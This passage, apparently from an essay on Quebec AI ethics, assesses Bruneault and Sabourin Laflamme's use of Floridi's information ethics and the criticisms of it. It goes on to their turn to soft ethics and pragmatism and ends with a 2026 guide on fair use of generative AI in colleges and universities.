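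The two authors had criticised AI guidelines for listing general principles without ranking them, but their own proposal has much the same problem. It gives little help to a hospital that wants to train a diagnostic program on its patients' records. Under the proposal, the records are part of the patients, but better diagnosis would also help patients flourish. Doyle (2010), in *A critique of information ethics*, had already complained that the practical implications of Floridi's theory are mostly unclear. In *Droit et soft ethics dans l'encadrement normatif de l'IA* (2022), the two authors wrote that debates about the foundations of moral theory are too abstract for the specific ethical issues of AI systems.

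### Does everything that exists have value?

Brey agrees with much of Floridi's case. He would welcome a general foundation for computer ethics, and he accepts that some inanimate objects deserve moral respect, but he rejects the step from some objects to all of them. Floridi starts from the respect people have for certain rocks and works of cultural heritage. He looks for the minimum these share with everything else people value for its own sake, finds that they are all informational objects, and concludes that every informational object has intrinsic value, a worth of its own that it can't lose.

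Brey answers that people can respect a thing without thinking it has intrinsic value. They respect a neighbour's hammer because the neighbour needs it, and a flag because of what it stands for. And even if rocks and paintings both had intrinsic value, they might have it for different reasons. Floridi assumes without argument that there must be one reason common to all cases. Each objection defeats Floridi's argument, although someone might still find a better one. Doyle likewise thinks Floridi fails to show that the moral community extends beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences.

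Brey also objects that if things have value simply as informational objects, they all have equal value, and a human being is worth no more than a vat of toxic waste. Floridi does say that this value is minimal and can be overridden, and Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme can point to the special status they reserve for humans. But Brey anticipated such replies, and objected that any additional worth has to come from outside the theory. The replies do avoid equating people with waste, but they leave the intrinsic value of everything else with almost no influence on real decisions. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme's idea that value depends on organisation would produce a ranking from within the theory, but a poor one, because the files of a secret police may be far better organised than a shoebox of family letters.

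Capurro's disagreement is more fundamental, because he denies that value is a property of things at all. In his view, diamonds are worth something only because people trade and want them, and moral value arises when people recognise one another. He also thinks the principles cannot be put into practice. Anyone who deletes spam or a virus destroys information, and over 40 billion of the nearly 97 billion emails sent each day in 2007 were spam. Floridi had distinguished objects from messages and held that messages which deny existence deserve no respect, but Capurro finds the distinction unclear. He adds that by 2004 Floridi and his co-author Jeff Sanders had softened the claim that all destruction of data is evil, and he thinks this change contradicts the claim that all information objects have intrinsic value. That charge is too strong, because deleting an object that has intrinsic value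 can still be justified if other considerations override that value.

Capurro also asks how anyone could prevent entropy, a physical process that includes their own death. In the 2013 book, Floridi writes of "metaphysical entropy" and equates it with non-being. This removes the confusion with physics, but it would not make the concept easier for an engineer to apply.

In the last chapter of that book, Floridi defends the theory against nineteen objections, including that its egalitarianism is untenable and that he wrongly infers respect from value. In the preface, he writes that people who find the theory counterintuitive accept that the Earth spins at about a thousand miles an hour and that whales are not fish, so they should be equally willing to follow an argument in ethics. The comparison is only partly fair, because astronomers can overrule intuition with measurements and moral philosophers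 have nothing equivalent. A moral theory that conflicts with strong intuitions therefore needs an especially good argument, and Brey has shown that Floridi's argument has a gap.

Brey proposes to save much of the theory by basing it on respect instead of intrinsic value. Many inanimate things, though not all, would deserve respect because of their actual or potential value for persons. This would suit Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme rather well, because their arguments don't depend on everything having intrinsic value. Their privacy example requires only that data be part of a person, and their concern for the artificial environment requires only that people live in it.

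### The three conditions and the missing politics

The two authors claim that information ethics meets all three of their conditions. It can meet the first, which is to avoid determinism and neutrality, because Floridi regards technology as an environment that people build and that shapes them. The third condition is to update the classical theories on a coherent basis. Information ethics has an explicit basis, but its most distinctive claim lacks a sound argument, and Brey's repair would bring information ethics closer to the human-centred theories it was supposed to revise.

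The proposal is weakest on the second condition, placing ethical questions in their social and political setting. The authors rely on the levels of abstraction and on four political ideas from Floridi: a new definition of power, deterritorialisation, the separation of identity and coherence, and the continual questioning of consent. They name these in a single sentence and say they can't develop them there. Deterritorialisation presumably concerns activity that isn't confined by national borders, as when a company in one country sets the rules for public debate in another. The separation of identity and coherence is harder to interpret, but may mean that groups can now act together without a common identity such as nationality. The authors add that information ethics complements the critical political perspective on power, which they had no space to discuss.

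A theory can be compatible with an analysis of power without containing one. If the delivery company that tracks its couriers gave them better maps and a complete record of their earnings, every courier would be better informed, which looks like an improvement by the four principles. But the company would keep its advantage in bargaining. One could object that nobody flourishes under another's control. That premise is plausible, but it comes from political philosophy and can't be derived from the principles about entropy.

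Floridi's own work offered Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault limited help with questions of power. In an early text, Floridi wrote that the digital divide affects "individuals rather than societies", and Capurro objects that it affects whole continents. Floridi's 2013 book has a chapter on "distributed morality", the way many small actions can add up to a morally important result. But its examples are charitable shopping, a Co-operative Bank scheme, online donations and peer-to-peer lending, and none of them is an obvious case of one group gaining power over another. In 2023 Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault cited Floridi's idea to argue that the many people who design, develop and deploy AI share moral responsibility for it, but they turned to other philosophers for an account of power.

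## From information ethics to a social and political ethics, 2022 to 2026

While Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme were looking for better foundations for AI ethics, Martin (2021), also writing on the philosophy of technology in Quebec, attacked the field itself. In *L’éthique de l’intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0*, he called AI ethics a discourse that makes the technology socially acceptable without protecting anyone from it. His title recalls *Misère de la philosophie*, in which Karl Marx accused the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon of criticising capitalism while leaving its foundations intact.

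Martin mainly objects that ethicists get involved too late. They ask how to program a self-driving car, but not whether anyone should develop one. The public hears that experts are dealing with the risks, and development continues. His examples come mostly from Montreal. In a 2017 newspaper article, Jocelyn Maclure dismissed fears of superintelligence, relying on researchers who were themselves building AI. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who launched the Montreal Declaration, later joined Mila, Yoshua Bengio's AI institute, and sat on a federal advisory council that Bengio chaired. The agency Montréal International used the city's reputation for ethics to attract investors.

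These examples show that some ethicists worked closely with developers and that promoters profited from their work. They don't show that ethics never stops a project, and one of Martin's own footnotes suggests that it can. Mila designed a COVID-19 tracing application, which by Martin's account the federal government turned down because Mila wanted to collect location, health and demographic data. That is the kind of liberal privacy objection Martin considers ineffective. Yet Daniel Weinstock, a law professor who advised Mila on the ethics of the application, had praised its protection of privacy. In this case, the privacy principle was useful mainly when applied by people who didn't work with the developer.

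Martin takes the theory behind the examples from the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis and the Quebec sociologist Michel Freitag. Castoriadis held that ethics became fashionable because politics was in crisis. People had stopped trying to decide together what kind of society they wanted, and settled for rules of private conduct. Freitag added that societies once used culture and law to limit technology in advance, whereas experts now attach values to it afterwards. Martin concludes that people need democratic control of technology and an end to the capitalist form of society.

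Ouellet (2021), in *Pour une théorie critique de la gouvernance algorithmique et de l’intelligence artificielle*, traced the same loss of control through economic history. In the early twentieth century, large corporations produced more than people wanted to buy, so marketers learned to watch and influence consumers. Digital platforms now do this automatically. They turn social interactions into data, which they profit from and use to steer behaviour. People can read a law and argue about whether it is just, but when a program adjusts what each person sees, there is no common rule to dispute. Ouellet therefore finds demands for privacy and transparent algorithms necessary but superficial. Some of his history is speculative. He links rule-based AI to the hierarchical companies of the post-war years and neural networks to the looser companies that followed, but a similar structure doesn't show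 that one produced the other.

Neither critic addresses Bruneault by name in these articles, although Ouellet's appeared in the same issue of *tic&société* and both men took part in the research group GRISQ. Ouellet asks how anyone can criticise algorithmic governance while sharing its basic assumptions, a question that affects the 2021 proposal. He blames cybernetics, the post-war science of control and communication, for reducing every distinction to information. Floridi's view that people are informational beings looks vulnerable to this criticism. But Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme had used that view to argue that a company which misuses personal data wrongs the person, so using the vocabulary of algorithmic governance need not mean accepting its politics.

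### What the law leaves out

*Droit et soft ethics dans l'encadrement normatif de l'IA* (2022) answers the general suspicion of AI ethics, without citing Martin or Ouellet. Its two authors grant that some companies engage in "ethics washing": they publish codes of ethics for their image, change nothing in their practices, and use the codes to argue against regulation. Disgust at this has led to what the legal scholar Elettra Bietti calls "ethics bashing", dismissing AI ethics as useless or even harmful because it distracts legislators. The two authors reply that without ethics, legislators would have no reasons for choosing one law over another, since a law separates the legal from the illegal but can't establish which legal systems are worth having. They add that everyone would also lack guidance on matters the law doesn't cover.

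This is a good answer to people who want law instead of ethics. It only partly answers Martin, who wants more moral argument, in politics and before the technology exists. The authors accept his question for particular systems, because they want ethical assessment to include whether anyone should deploy a system at all, but they don't extend it to the economic order that produces them.

They borrow a distinction from Floridi to relate ethics to law. Hard ethics comes before the law and concerns the principles that should guide legislators and the moral validity of existing laws. Soft ethics comes after the law and concerns what people should do with a particular system beyond what the law requires. (Near the end of the article they once reverse the two positions, which must be a slip because it contradicts their own definitions.) In the case of the delivery company that tracks its couriers,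 the hard question is whether the law should let a company set fees by a secret program, and the soft question is whether this company should use one while the law allows it.

Soft ethics has a large role. The AI bills then before European and Canadian legislators reserved strict assessment for high-risk systems, and the authors expected the vast majority of systems to be exempt. They also don't want the law to cover everything. Following the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, they argue that a state that turned all of ethics into law would impose one idea of the good life on everyone. Law also has to be stable and predictable, and moral reflection isn't always.

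The authors treat law and ethics as equal sources of norms, and they judge norms by their effects on what people do rather than by how they were adopted. Soft ethics has difficulty meeting this standard, since research they cite found that codes of ethics have almost no effect unless a company builds them into its culture and defines them precisely in practice. A company that breaks a law risks a penalty, while one that ignores an ethical assessment may risk only its reputation.

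Their best evidence of an effect comes from legislation. In 2019 a group of experts wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission that included transparency and human oversight, and in 2021 the Commission put both principles into its proposed AI law. Here ethics prepared the way for regulation, which counts against the charge that ethics merely distracts legislators. But the principles could become binding only because the Commission had the power to propose a law.

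### Experts, participants and principles

The authors then ask what form soft ethics should take, and map the options along two axes. They take the first from Federica Lucivero's work on the ethical assessment of new technologies. At one end, assessors study a technology in its context, as the expert committees that advised governments from the 1970s did. At the other end, they start from moral principles, as ethics committees in medicine and research traditionally did. The authors add a second axis, which runs from assessment by experts alone to assessment by the people the technology affects. Real practices fall somewhere between the extremes on both axes.

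Each of the four zones has its own weakness. Suppose a transport authority is thinking of installing cameras that recognise faces in its stations.

- **Context and experts.** Engineers measure how often the cameras misidentify people. Their results are precise, but they don't justify the error rate they consider acceptable, and no outsider is there to notice their biases.
- **Context and participants.** Passengers explain how the cameras would change their journeys. They can't match the engineers' precision, and the organisers may record what passengers accept without examining their reasons. At worst, the authority consults them only to avoid a protest.
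- **Principles and participants.** Citizens write a charter on privacy and safety. They state their values openly but say little about these cameras, and without philosophical training they may produce an unranked list of principles that conflict.
- **Principles and experts.** Philosophers discuss surveillance and human dignity in general and lose sight of the stations. If the company's engineers write the charter instead, they know the technology but lack the philosophy.

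The authors want a method from the centre of the map, one that examines principles in context and brings experts together with the people affected. They warn that simply adding the four approaches together is not enough, but they leave how to combine them to later research. This is a serious omission, because a method can be near the centre and still be poor, as it would be if an authority held one hurried meeting with a few passengers, an engineer and a philosopher.

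Their example of a mixed method is Z-Inspection, a process in which specialists from several disciplines assess a particular AI system together with the people responsible for deploying it. They work through realistic scenarios of how people might use the system, including uses its designers never thought of. The process takes its framework from the 2019 European guidelines. It has the contextual detail that most charters lack, but it is a less convincing example of participation because, as the authors describe it, the people affected by a system's decisions have no definite role, unlike those responsible for the system. The process also relies on a ready-made list of principles, which the assessors would have to question as well as apply if they followed the authors' own account of ethics.

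### The pragmatist turn

That account comes from American pragmatism, the tradition of Charles Sanders Peirce and John Dewey. The authors emphasise three pragmatist views. Pragmatists hold that no principle is the final foundation of all the others, because people may have to revise any belief. They regard oppositions such as individual and society, or technology and society, as useful for analysis but not as divisions between independent things. They also think people should doubt a belief when a particular problem gives them reason to, instead of doubting everything at once.

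The first feature is hard to reconcile with the two philosophers' position in 2021, when they warned against borrowing from several moral theories and demanded a coherent theoretical basis. In 2023, Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault considered it preferable to draw on several theories when thinking about a specific problem. They can defend the change, since using a theory to find questions doesn't require accepting it as a foundation. But when two theories lead to conflicting answers about what to do, people still have to choose. Information ethics also lost its central place. In 2022 the authors still praised it but used only Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics.

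They presented the fuller argument at a computer ethics conference in Chicago in 2023. It begins with what they call the social deficit of moral philosophy. They argue that modern theories concentrate on what an individual ought to will and neglect the conditions that make acting on it possible. When people bring this habit into AI ethics and also treat technology as a neutral tool, the result is a sociotechnical deficit. For example, a company's code of ethics may require engineers to prevent discrimination, but repeating that principle to them achieves nothing if they lack the necessary data and the authority to delay a launch. In her own talk that year, Sabourin Laflamme likewise proposed making the analysis of such obstacles part of ethics.

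The authors find the remedy in Dewey, who regarded ethics as collective inquiry. People start from a problem they have met, propose a response, try it and learn from the result, and they may revise their principles as well as their methods. For example, couriers might notice that their fees fall whenever they are short of work. They could compare records, question the engineers and managers, and agree to try a different formula. The trial might show that a guaranteed minimum matters more to them than a high average, and so change their idea of a fair fee.

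Bruneault was partly returning to Apel's principle of hearing everyone as an equal, which he had defended in 2012. The 2023 paper turns this into a practical demand that everyone with a stake in an AI system, including marginalised groups, take part in assessing it. Dewey adds experiment to the discussion Apel calls for, so people can make changes before they have settled every principle. This helps when a technology is already in use.

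The authors draw on Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher in the tradition of critical theory, for an account of power. Feenberg classifies views of technology by two questions, whether technology carries values and whether people can control it. Instrumentalists think it is neutral and under control. Determinists, in his sense, think it is neutral but develops by itself, and substantialists think it carries values and escapes control. Critical theorists think it carries values but that people could choose differently. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme were already moving toward this last view in 2021, when they rejected both neutrality and inevitability. Feenberg's two questions also separate beliefs about values from beliefs about control, which their single scale from substantialism to instrumentalism had combined.

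On Feenberg's account, groups with conflicting interests shape a technology, and their relative power affects which design is adopted. The courier company's program sets pay as low as each courier will accept because the company chose that aim, and couriers had no say in it. Information ethics had little to offer them, but Feenberg's "technical democracy" suggests remedying this by giving the people affected some influence over the design.

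Martin also uses Feenberg, and reaches a more radical conclusion. He agrees with Feenberg that many researchers study the small groups around one device and forget class and the wider political setting. Ouellet makes a similar complaint about constructivist pragmatism, which in his view treats social life as a collection of practices with no society to connect them. This criticism applies less to the 2023 paper than to the 2022 map, because the paper names unequal power, the free market and surveillance capitalism as the setting of AI. Still, an inquiry that starts from one company's fees could easily end there, even if every competitor uses the same kind of program. The pragmatist's best reply is that people can discover the common cause by comparing many such inquiries, but can't work out which formula to try next from a theory of capitalism alone.

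The shared responsibility that the authors take from Floridi fits the facts better than a search for one guilty engineer, but it can also help everyone avoid blame, as when the programmer blames the manager, who blames the client. To prevent that, people would have to divide responsibility according to what each person knew and could have changed, and the authors offer no rule for doing so.

Their democratic proposal has a larger gap, since they don't say who convenes the deliberation. If the delivery company does, it can invite the most satisfied couriers, exclude the question of fees and advertise the meeting as proof of its good conduct. Participation would then become another form of ethics washing. A union or a public authority would be a more independent host, but the company could refuse to open its program to them unless a law or a contract required it to.

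The authors also don't explain what would oblige a powerful company to accept the result. Suppose the couriers, the customers and the company's own engineers agree on a new formula, and the directors reject it because it costs too much. The couriers would have good arguments, and perhaps public sympathy, but no way to change the fee. In 2022 the authors acknowledged that soft ethics might reveal a need for new laws, but left the relation between law, ethics and politics to a later study. Martin calls for new political bodies to set limits to technology and the economy, but he doesn't describe how they would work either, or how people might obtain them from those who now hold power.

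### In colleges and universities

The authors' practical work has been mostly in education. In February 2022, they and Mondoux published a framework for teachers in higher education that sets out the competences students need in AI ethics.

Four years later, Boivin, Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault (2026) published *Guide pratique pour un usage équitable et inclusif de l’intelligence artificielle générative*, a guide for managers and teaching staff in colleges and universities. They concentrate on how generative AI may harm fairness and inclusion, because they think the literature has paid more attention to the benefits. They compare two universities that encourage students to use AI in a course. The richer one pays for a powerful model, while students at the poorer one have to rely on free versions that make more mistakes, so equally able students may get different results. Lending everyone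 the same software wouldn't be enough, since students also differ in equipment, internet connections and skills.

To address unequal access, Boivin and colleagues recommend training of equivalent quality for everyone in the institution. They give the example of a teacher who has to learn about AI alone, in her own time, and whose students then get unclear rules. For students with disabilities, they want institutions to check whether a tool meets an actual need, and warn against using it as an excuse to cut human support. An assistant that sends constant reminders may distract a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They also hold that users have to understand the biases of AI systems, and that institutions should make sure these systems don't reproduce or amplify discrimination.

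This carries out a good part of the programme against the social deficit, because Boivin and colleagues look at money, training and working methods before they judge what an individual student does with AI. They do less on the democratic part. They present the guide as an aid to reflection rather than a complete set of norms, and they leave out institutional governance and teachers' working conditions. A manager at the poorer university can use the guide to recognise the injustice, but would still need a larger budget to give students the better model.
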